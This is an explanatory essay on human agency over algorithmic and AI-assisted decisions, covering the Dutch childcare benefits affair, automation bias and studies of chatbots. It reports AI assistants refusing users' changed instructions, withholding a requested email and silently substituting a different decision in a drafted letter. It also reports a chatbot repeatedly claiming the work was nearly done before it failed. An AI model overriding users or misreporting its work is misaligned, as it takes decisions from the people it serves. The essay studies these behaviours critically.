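In the Netherlands, a fraud label from the tax office affected how other offices treated the same people. The Dutch Tax Administration pays parents an advance towards childcare costs and settles the amount later. For years it wrongly accused parents of fraud and demanded the money back. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, puts the number of families in the tens of thousands. The main official accounts are a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), and investigations by the Dutch Data Protection Authority.

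A statistical model scored parents' applications, and staff examined the riskiest by hand. In 2020 the Data Protection Authority found that the model had unlawfully used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator of risk. The Administration also kept records of second nationalities, which have no bearing on a Dutch citizen's entitlement, and in 2018 it still held them for about 1.4 million people. If staff suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they could stop payments to all the parents who used it before establishing whether any particular parent had done something wrong.

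Under the recovery rules, a parent who came under suspicion could have to repay a very large sum. If she had received 10,000 euros and had to contribute 2,000 of her own, but could prove only 1,900 of that contribution, the Administration could demand back the whole 10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019.

A parent who could not repay might ask for a payment plan based on her income, but she could not have one if staff had recorded "intent or gross negligence" against her. The Administration also refused to take part in voluntary debt settlements for people with this label. A municipal debt counsellor needs the creditors' agreement to arrange a settlement, so a tax official's judgment about a childcare claim could prevent the counsellor from settling all of the family's debts together.

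The Administration also kept a separate list of fraud signals, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which covered about 270,000 people when the Administration shut it down in 2020. Many had no connection with childcare benefits. An entry could lead to stricter checks, and other public bodies also received information from the list. People generally did not know they were on it, so they could not ask for a correction. Even a correction would not have changed what another office had already copied or decided. The Data Protection Authority found that the list included wrong and outdated entries and that the Administration had kept data for too long. It fined the Administration 2.75 million euros over its use of nationality and 3.7 million over the FSV.

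O'Sullivan gives the software too large a role in calling the affair a prime example of a model that pursued financial recovery without regard for due process. The parliamentary committee concluded that ministers, the legislature and the courts, as well as the Administration, had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned over the report in January 2021. A fairer model would have chosen different parents to investigate, but they would still have faced the same recovery rules and the same label.

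### Ji's "illusion of opting"

So far the people affected had little say in the choice. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, is concerned with people who do choose, for example a career or a course of study, with help from AI. He takes the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big decisions that change the person who makes them, are hard to reverse, and leave her aware of the life she did not take. She contrasted it with drifting, in which someone ends up in a new life through a series of small steps. The argument has four premises:

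1. People often face big decisions before they know what they want. They form their aims by trying things out, and cannot fully judge a future before living it.
2. The ability to form, question and revise aims depends on support such as teachers, role models and chances to experiment. Disadvantaged people have less of this support.
3. AI systems rank paths, estimate chances of success and recommend a next step. This can make one future look settled before the person has examined its costs and alternatives.
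4. The person still accepts, applies or declines, so an observer sees an ordinary choice.

Ji concludes that people can keep choosing among options while becoming less able to question the aims behind them. Even an accurate, fair and well-supervised system could have this effect.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, an empirical claim for which Ji offers no data. His two examples do not supply the missing evidence. One is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry. A chatbot told him it had negotiated a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and sent him to meet an agent who did not exist. That was a false statement of fact, and the guard seems to have been quite able to contest it, since he printed over 500 pages of the conversation and took them to the company's office. In the other example, a changing labour market is enough to explain a student's problem. She chooses computer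 science because AI has made it look valuable, then finds that AI has reduced the number of entry-level jobs.

One could also object that people and institutions have always framed choices. A careers teacher who steers working-class pupils away from university may never state the assumption behind her advice, and may not know she holds it. Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable, but sees a particular danger in AI because it compresses many loose influences, which a person could revisit, into a single quick path.

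The objection is strongest where a system has an explicit target. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that cost was the wrong measure because they could check the software's target. The method in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* needed a sample of only 1,024 patients to compare total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible targets. Nobody can run a comparable test on a careers teacher. Such an audit can establish whether cost is a good measure of need, but not whether the hospital should give priority to need.

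Ji's worry is more plausible for conversations with a language model, which have no single target that anyone could inspect. Researchers could test it by giving some students a chatbot and others a human adviser, and later asking which alternatives they considered and whether they changed their plans. Without such evidence, Ji has identified a possible harm but given no reason to think it is common.

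### When an earlier conversation overrides a later instruction

Recent experiments test a narrower kind of framing within conversations. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studies what happens when a user changes course after settling on one view of a problem with a language model. Yang uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases in which the model's picture of the user overrides the new instruction without permission.

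Yang first collected 118 public reports of related behaviour. In one, an assistant refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day, which it took as a sign of procrastination. People post such stories because they are striking, so the collection cannot show how often this happens.

The second study tested six models in 270 conversations. A simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing his removal of an employee, Alex, then asked for a message that went against the direction of the discussion. In most conversations he had defended the removal, sometimes with doubts, and now wanted to offer Alex the job back. In the others he had come to regret it and now wanted to announce an external search. The models produced the message in 197 conversations (73%). GPT-5.5 complied in all 45 of its conversations, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied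 in 4. Yang also gave five of the models, including Claude, the same requests without any earlier conversation, and they complied all 130 times.

Compliance was sometimes partial. Of the 197 messages, 71 contained changes that the executive had not requested, most often an apology or softer wording. In another test, a founder decided during the conversation to keep his company private and asked for an email informing the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out the decision, while 45 withheld the email and 36 included an email describing a pause or delay instead.

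Some of this resistance is defensible. The executive gave no reason for reversing himself, and a human assistant who had just heard ten rounds of argument for the opposite decision might well ask what had changed. Writing a different decision into the email is much harder to defend.

In the third study, Yang had 360 participants manage an imaginary $10,000 investment and write a letter supporting it, with help from an AI assistant whose replies were scripted. After bad news, all of them chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. When it complied, 53 of 60 people (88%) sent the letter. When it openly resisted or asked permission to give its view, between 47% and 61% sent a letter, and all of those letters were cancellations. In another group of 60, the assistant supplied a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference. Forty-five people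 sent it, and seven sent a cancellation.

Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said that they wanted a suspension, but they may have changed their minds for other reasons, since 43% of the people whose assistant complied also ended up preferring one. The clearest evidence is the other 11, who sent a suspension letter but still said that they wanted to cancel. Participants could not edit the letter, and no real money was at stake. Yang excluded 125 people who took part during a technical problem, though including them barely changes the results.

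Yang's "lock-in" differs from the lock-in of a benefits office because leaving can take almost no effort. In the second study, a user could probably have got the message by opening a new conversation. That may be less true of assistants that remember users between conversations, which Yang did not test. A user also has to notice the problem before trying to avoid it. People who received the substituted letter rated the assistant about the same for questioning their decision (2.57 on a seven-point scale) as people whose assistant had complied (2.52).

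## What human agency over a decision consists of

Eleven people in Yang's investment experiment still wanted to cancel an investment but sent a letter that suspended it instead. They had weighed the bad news for themselves and knew what they wanted. They lost only one part of their agency over the decision, which was acting on that preference.

Agency over a decision has four parts. A person forms aims by working out what she wants and what matters to her. She judges the case by those aims. The outcome depends on her judgment, in that a different conclusion would have led to a different outcome. And she can revise the decision later, when the facts or her aims change.

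Different people control these parts of a benefits decision. The legislature decides what the benefit is for, a caseworker judges the claim and signs the decision, and a tribunal can reverse it if the claimant appeals. So "human control" of a decision always means a particular person's control over some part of it. If the software would refuse the claim whatever the caseworker thought, she has no effect on the outcome, even if she agrees with it.

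Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, describe two Americans who lost different parts of their agency over a decision. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas was refused a job at the Red Cross after an automated background check listed a drug charge against another Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. She found the error and could judge what had happened, but she could not get it revised because ChoicePoint, the company behind the report, would not fix it. At least ten other companies also had false information about her. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after an accident left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. The manager of her apartment complex had him screened with a product called CrimSAFE, which reported a disqualifying criminal record without describing it. Mikhail had no convictions. Nobody would tell Arroyo what the charge was, so she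 could not contest it, and the manager who formally turned Mikhail away had no details to judge the case by either.

Rubel and colleagues distinguish practical agency, the ability to plan and to act on one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to understand one's situation and decide what to think of it. They argue that people have a claim to information about any system that affects an important part of their lives, even when it is too late to act on that information, though other interests can outweigh the claim. Arroyo had good reason to want to know that software had assessed her son and ignored his condition. People like Taylor also have a claim to correct false information if doing so would reduce the harm.

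### Autonomy, power and responsibility

Autonomy means governing oneself. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) divides it into competence, which includes planning and self-control, and authenticity, which requires that a person's values really be her own. Agency is broader, since someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint acts, and probably judges the situation well, but does not govern herself. Both autonomy and agency involve forming aims, and Ji's "illusion of opting" would damage that process.

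Agency differs from power, which is the ability to bring things about and which researchers have tried to measure formally. A manager who signs 800 refusals without reading them has the power to stop any of them but is not judging them. A prisoner may have very little power and still understand her situation and act on her values within it.

A person can remain responsible for a decision after losing agency over it. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a research review, notes that the person supervising a semi-automated system may have to answer for its failures. For example, a caseworker who has only three minutes to review each file will still have her name on the refusal.

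### The feeling of control

People usually feel that they control their actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions a proposal that losing it is one reason operators struggle to take back control when automated equipment fails.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested how automation affects the feeling of control. Thirteen people from the French aerospace lab, with no particular expertise in controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated plane. When another plane appeared in its path, avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to carry it out. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three. At the second level the software chose a heading,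 at the third it also set the heading, and at the highest it did everything while the participant watched.

After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the planes were clear of each other, and the participant estimated the delay. People tend to perceive a shorter gap between an action and its effect when the action was voluntary, so researchers use these estimates as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. The estimates grew longer with each step of automation, although the increase was not significant for the shortest delay. Participants also rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, and the ratings fell with each step. Longer estimates went closely with lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84, though each person's correlation was based on only four points.

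In three of the four conditions, participants pressed the same button, and the plane would not have turned unless they did. Yet they felt less like the cause when the software had chosen the heading. An employee who approves a draft ruling may likewise feel that the ruling isn't really hers, even where the law requires her approval.

In this experiment, people's sense of control matched their actual control because everyone could see what the software was doing. Berberian and colleagues note that the two often differ when it is unclear who is in control. A caseworker who types her own reasons under each recommendation might feel fully in charge even if she has never reached a different conclusion from the software's. A survey asking staff whether they feel in control is therefore weak evidence that they are.

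### Freedom as non-domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks people who depend on someone else's goodwill are not free, even if nobody stops them from doing what they want. On a common view, they would be free. One of his examples, which Prospect recounts, is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald has great power over her but denies her nothing. If his kindness were enough to make her free, she could gain her freedom by flattering him, which seems absurd.

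Pettit calls Nora's condition domination. In his 1997 definition, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143*, one person dominates another by having a power to interfere "on an arbitrary basis". This means roughly at will, without having to justify the interference or consider the other person's interests. Freedom as non-domination is the absence of such power, whether or not anyone uses it.

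A claimant who receives her full benefit every month is dominated in this sense if a manager could stop it without giving a reason. Software can improve her position by applying a published rule to everyone, so that her benefit depends less on a clerk's mood. But if the software's supplier can change the threshold without telling anyone, 10,000 claimants depend on the supplier's goodwill.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, accept non-domination as one condition of freedom and add another, quality of agency. A person's beliefs and desires should be authentic and competently formed, and she needs adequate options and social support to act on them. They imagine someone who grew up in a closed religious community whose leaders restricted what she could read. As an adult she has the money to leave and nobody would stop her, but she has never had the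 chance to form different aims. Algorithms can reduce quality of agency by conditioning people to keep checking an app, by exploiting the limits of human attention and reasoning, or by creating toxic social environments.

The added condition raises the question of who decides whether a person's aims are authentic. An official who could set aside a claimant's wishes as inauthentic would have the arbitrary power Pettit objects to. Rubel and colleagues say their example doesn't justify such a conclusion about real people. It seems safer to protect the circumstances in which people form aims, such as access to information and alternatives, than to let anyone rule on the aims themselves.

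### Four test cases

A driver who follows her navigation app has chosen where to go, handed over only the choice of route, and can ignore the app at any junction. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbot conversations, argues that people who have GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars are not disempowered, since they can still see the world accurately and act on their values. That seems right while the GPS works. If the app picks a route that takes ten minutes longer than necessary, the driver will probably never know. She has little agency over the route but keeps her agency over the journey, and most people would accept that trade.

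A patient who accepts a surgeon's advice cannot assess the medicine herself, but she can judge whether she wants the operation, given its risks, and the surgeon needs her consent. She has agency over the decision even though she cannot undo the operation afterwards. Revising a decision must therefore include more than reversing its outcome. People may still be able to change how they make the next such choice. The patient can find another surgeon, and the hospital can stop offering the operation.

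A gambler who asks a casino to refuse her entry for five years gives up some agency, because she may want to go in next year and be turned away. But she gives it up for an aim she formed herself, expecting her later judgment to be worse. The ban covers one activity, ends on a known date and binds nobody else. A government that signs a thirty-year contract for assessment software mostly binds other people, including future voters who are now children, so the gambler's justification does not apply to it.

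The hardest case is a woman who always follows an adviser that is always right about how she can get what she wants. Her aims still shape the outcome, because the adviser would recommend something else if she wanted something else. But if she has stopped judging the advice, she would follow bad advice just as readily, and her good results depend on the adviser staying right, much as Nora's comfort depends on Torvald staying kind. If she would have caught a mistake, she has kept her agency. Her record of perfect agreement would be the same in both cases, so, like the 5% overturn rate, it can't show whether she has kept her agency. Being right about how to reach her aims is different from being right about what they should be, and if the adviser settled her aims as well, her only part in the decision would be to carry it out.

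### Does habitual delegation destroy agency?

The last case suggests a general argument against letting software decide things day after day:

1. To have agency over a kind of decision, a person must be able to judge cases of that kind.
2. People keep the ability to judge only by using it.
3. Someone who habitually delegates a kind of decision stops using that ability.
4. So she eventually loses it.
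5. Someone who cannot judge has no basis for overruling the system or taking the decision back.

It follows that habitual delegation destroys her agency over that kind of decision, even if she keeps a formal right to intervene. The second premise is an empirical claim, and it is too strong, since some skills last for years without practice. A weaker version has some support. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which auditors who had mostly worked with decision-support software performed worse on audit tasks than others with similar experience.

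The usual reply rejects the first premise on the grounds that delegating is itself an exercise of agency. Someone who hires an accountant decides what she wants done, chooses who will do it, and spends the time on something she cares about more. She can notice a missed deadline without knowing any tax law. Buijsman and colleagues similarly note that giving up autonomy in one task can help people achieve their larger goals, as when a programmer becomes worse at writing code alone but produces better code with an AI assistant, although they worry much more about giving up control over decisions and values. If delegating is an exercise of agency, a person needs to be able to judge her delegate, which may be much easier than judging every case.

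The reply works only under three conditions, which follow from the parts of agency. One is that the delegation is informed, because handing over a decision serves a person's aims only if she knows roughly what she is handing over. The hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study meant to delegate the search for patients with the greatest needs, but the software forecast patients' costs. To avoid this mistake, the hospital needed to know what the software predicted and where its predictions were likely to be wrong, which did not require reading the code.

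The delegation must also be revocable. A choice made ten years ago is weak evidence of what someone wants today, so today's results reflect that person's agency only if they could take the decision back and prefer not to. The option to take it back must exist in practice, not only formally. The benefits office is free to abandon its risk score, but doing so would cost 9 million, more than its budget allows. The gambler's ban is a limited exception because its purpose is to prevent a change of mind.

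Finally, somebody has to be able to notice when the procedure fails, or nobody will have a reason to use the right to revoke. Buijsman and colleagues observe that people can see when a shovel is broken, and that radiologists learn to recognise the conditions that spoil an MRI scan. But AI systems often fail without warning, and some give wildly wrong answers with high confidence.

The person who notices errors need not be the one who delegates the decisions. If 5% of the office's refusals are wrong, a reviewer who reopens 60 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If she recognises only half of the errors, the chance falls to about 78%. An office can therefore let most of its staff lose the skill of assessing claims, as long as it keeps a few people who are good at it and gives them time to review decisions.

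An office can habitually delegate decisions to software without losing agency over them, but it can easily lose that agency through neglect. The supplier updates the software and the office's knowledge of it goes out of date. It becomes more expensive to stop using the software, and the last experienced reviewers retire.

The reply also applies only to people who delegate their own decisions. The office, not the claimant, delegated the decision about her. Similarly, Taylor did not hire ChoicePoint, and Arroyo did not choose CrimSAFE. However carefully an organisation picks its software, the people it makes decisions about still need a way to learn the reasons for a decision and get it changed.

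### How chatbots respond when users hand over a decision

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested six behaviours they think support users' agency: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. A language model wrote 500 simulated user messages for each behaviour, and another model scored the replies of 25 chatbot models. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation.

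In the test of important decisions, the simulated user asked the model to make a major life choice for them, said they would act on the answer, and gave a reason the model should decide, such as being under stress. The average score was 39%. Anthropic's models averaged 60% and xAI's 18%, while OpenAI's ranged from 2% to 49%. A typical reply expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action.

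A recommendation alone does not take away anyone's agency, since surgeons make recommendations too. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that some users may reasonably prefer assistants with lower scores. The result for clarifying questions is more worrying, because a model cannot base its advice on a person's aims without knowing what they are. Some of the newest models tested, including GPT-5, did much better at asking these questions, scoring 62 to 81%.

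These scores should not carry much weight. Each test was a single message from an invented user. The scoring model agreed only moderately with the average rating of human judges (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), although the judges agreed with one another even less (0.32). Scores can also change quickly between generations of a model. Anthropic's scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90% with Claude 3.5 to between 12% and 24% with Claude 4. Newer models have come out since.

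### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, who studied real users, call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

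This definition concerns what happens to people, not what they are able to do. The resident with the bad draft counts as disempowered, although she could still have written her own comment. The woman with the perfect adviser would not count, even if she could no longer judge anything for herself. People could therefore lose much of their agency while the rate of situational disempowerment stays low.

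A user's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and shapes how the patient understands her own health. That position creates the potential for harm whether or not the doctor misuses it.

In one study, Claude models classified 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 a day. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development.

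Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably minimums, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so.

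Classification errors could also inflate the figures. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. In validation, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but an error of one level is enough to confuse moderate with severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

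To study change over time, they classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics does not fully explain this, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. But people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. For instance, as models improve, fewer users would rate a conversation just to complain about a simple mistake. The data cannot separate these explanations from a change in Claude's behaviour.

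Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. This was also true when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they seemed to have acted against their values, probably because many of those users had already expressed regret. A company that trained its chatbot only on such ratings might therefore encourage disempowering replies. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score possible replies in training, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such replies.

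When the study came out, two of its four authors, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They published their prompts so that others could apply the method to other chatbots, where the rates may be quite different.

People's own accounts are more positive. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of them daily chatbot users, through video diaries and long interviews. Many said chatbots had made them more capable, and this mattered more to them than the errors. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she credited it with helping her escape a religious cult. She knew it had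 failed and could have stopped using it, but decided the benefits were worth it. This is the kind of delegation the reply refers to.

Other participants were in a weaker position. Dagmar, a lawyer, said wrong answers could be so believable that she struggled to tell them from correct ones. Lila had come to believe that whatever ChatGPT wrote was better than her own work. Few participants felt more able to influence the labour market, government or the technology itself.

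The sample is small and consists mostly of early adopters. Several of the researchers work at Google, which has its own chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or may not last. To find out, someone would have to test what people can do without a chatbot, before and after a year of using one.

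## Why people follow automated recommendations, and what happens to their skill

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission and errors of commission. A caseworker makes an error of omission when she misses something because her software did not flag it, such as a forged payslip in a claim with a low risk score. She makes an error of commission when she follows a wrong recommendation, for instance by refusing a man whose file proves he is eligible. At the benefits office, a second reader could find the errors of commission by checking the 800 claims the software recommends refusing. The errors of omission are among the other 9,200 claims, which nobody has a particular reason to reopen.

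### The cockpit experiments

Much of the early research on automation bias took place in simulated cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did the same flying tasks with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended what to do. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed one button whenever the plane passed a point on the map and another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

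The aid failed on 12 of 100 events. On six of them, it gave no message when the student needed to respond. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events (41%), while students without it missed only 0.18 (3%). On the other six, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students did it anyway an average of 3.92 times (65%). All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one wrong recommendation.

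Yet the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without it, because the aid helped them on the 88 events where it worked. It raised their accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it was wrong. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good only if it failed on more than about 20% of events, assuming that all errors are equally serious and that people would treat a less reliable aid the same way. An organisation that looks only at average accuracy could therefore fail to notice that its staff had become much worse at catching the aid's mistakes.

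Later research has found the same tendency in professionals at work as in students in a simulator. In a 2012 systematic review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt concluded that automation bias was fairly robust across fields. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

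### Why people follow

The simplest explanation is that following advice saves effort. Checking a score means opening the file, and the check usually changes nothing. Skitka's results partly support this. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more of both kinds of error. But students with the aid reported as much difficulty and effort as those without it. They also underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were.

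Anchoring may also play a part. People who have seen a number tend to start from it and adjust too little. A caseworker who would have put a claim's risk at 0.3 might settle on 0.6 after seeing a score of 0.7. She won't feel that she has merely obeyed the software, because she has thought about the case. The mammogram results fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if the radiologists had simply deferred.

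People seem to trust a chatbot before it has proved accurate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot before answering again. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the chatbot 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes.

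People's initial trust in a chatbot may depend on what they think it is. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice.

Recent evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on software is weaker than one might expect, as an experiment with a 30-second limit (described below) shows. Time pressure ought to have this effect because a caseworker with three minutes for each file cannot read much beyond the score.

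The last mechanism is fear of blame. If a released defendant commits another crime, a judge who followed a recommendation can point to it, but one who went against it will have to explain herself. Albright (2023) studied bail judges in Kentucky, who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. According to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, adding recommendations changed the judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40%. Since the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant's risk, Albright suggests that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to them. It may also have saved them from having to work out what a score implied.

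Judges' behavior before elections is another sign of this fear. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual practice afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have helped the judges more than they helped public safety.

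### When people reject algorithms

In other experiments, people ignored software that would have helped them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, usually their own. Their pay depended on how accurate the chosen forecasts were. Most of the experiments involved forecasting how well business students would do. People who had watched the model at work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

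Later studies showed that the aversion has limits. The same three researchers reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people usually gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

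Much of the difference comes from whether people learn how the advice turned out. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against the model after seeing its errors, and Jones and colleagues' participants lost trust in a bad chatbot only when they received the answers. Benefits offices seldom get such feedback. If a claimant is wrongly refused money on the software's advice and doesn't appeal, her caseworker will never find out about the error.

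People may also follow advice when it confirms what they already believe and ignore it otherwise, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. They tested this and automation bias in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants making decisions about teachers' contracts saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or human experts, along with other evidence that conflicted with it. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the experts. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result, but participants followed a prediction more often when it matched an ethnic stereotype, regardless of whether it came from an algorithm or from people.

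Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence in their third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants and is the most relevant to government. They ran it shortly after the childcare benefits affair and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they could not test it. Their evidence for selective adherence so far comes from members of the public, not officials.

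These experiments are compatible with the cockpit studies because they made a different comparison. Skitka and colleagues compared people who had an aid with people who had none, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from software with advice from experts. People might follow both kinds of advice too readily, in which case the Dutch comparison would show no difference. The Dutch comparison is the relevant one for an office that has replaced a second caseworker's opinion with a score, but the cockpit studies are a better guide for an office whose caseworkers used to decide alone.

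### Judges and risk scores

In the randomised trial of the PSA described earlier, judges departed from its recommendation 30% of the time, compared with about 5% for the Spanish police who use VioGén. Whether the judges' higher rate is a good sign depends on which recommendations they reject.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops a way to estimate how accurate judges are when they override an algorithm's bail recommendations, and applies it to an American city. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Telling all judges to use more discretion would probably have made decisions worse, but banning overrides would have kept the best judges from using what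 they knew.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia changed their sentences in response to risk scores, but systematically departed from the associated recommendations. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. A 2019 version of the paper reports that the judges appeared to use the scores less over time, and that they gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high risk of reoffending.

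Leniency towards the young is a mistake only if preventing crime is the sole purpose of a sentence. Many judges think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing, and a score that predicts reoffending does not measure blame. The 90% figure for bail has the same limitation, because it compares judges with an algorithm on the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge who is bad at predicting who will offend may still have good aims that the score leaves out.

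The pattern in Kentucky is much harder to defend. Albright found that lenient recommendations there widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical risk scores received lenient bail. Defendants with the same recommendation were treated differently because some judges followed recommendations more than others.

### Language models and "cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where a person hands over a particular task, such as arithmetic, but keeps thinking about the problem.

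Their three experiments involved 1,372 people and seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants could consult the chatbot GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with a short explanation.

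In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, a large difference by the usual convention (Cohen's *h* = 0.81). People opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they accepted 79.8% of its wrong answers. Those with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77% compared with 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

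The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway, and those who opened the chatbot may have been the ones who were stuck. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Across accurate and faulty trials together, people with the chatbot got about 51% right, slightly more than people without it, because the chatbot was wrong half the time and people on their own were wrong more often than that.

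The second experiment, with 485 people, gave half of them only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit reduced their accuracy but did not make them depend more on the chatbot. They accepted 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6% for people with unlimited time, and opened it slightly less often. This may be because consulting a chatbot takes time too. A risk score that is already on the screen takes a hurried caseworker almost no time to read, so time pressure could matter more for her.

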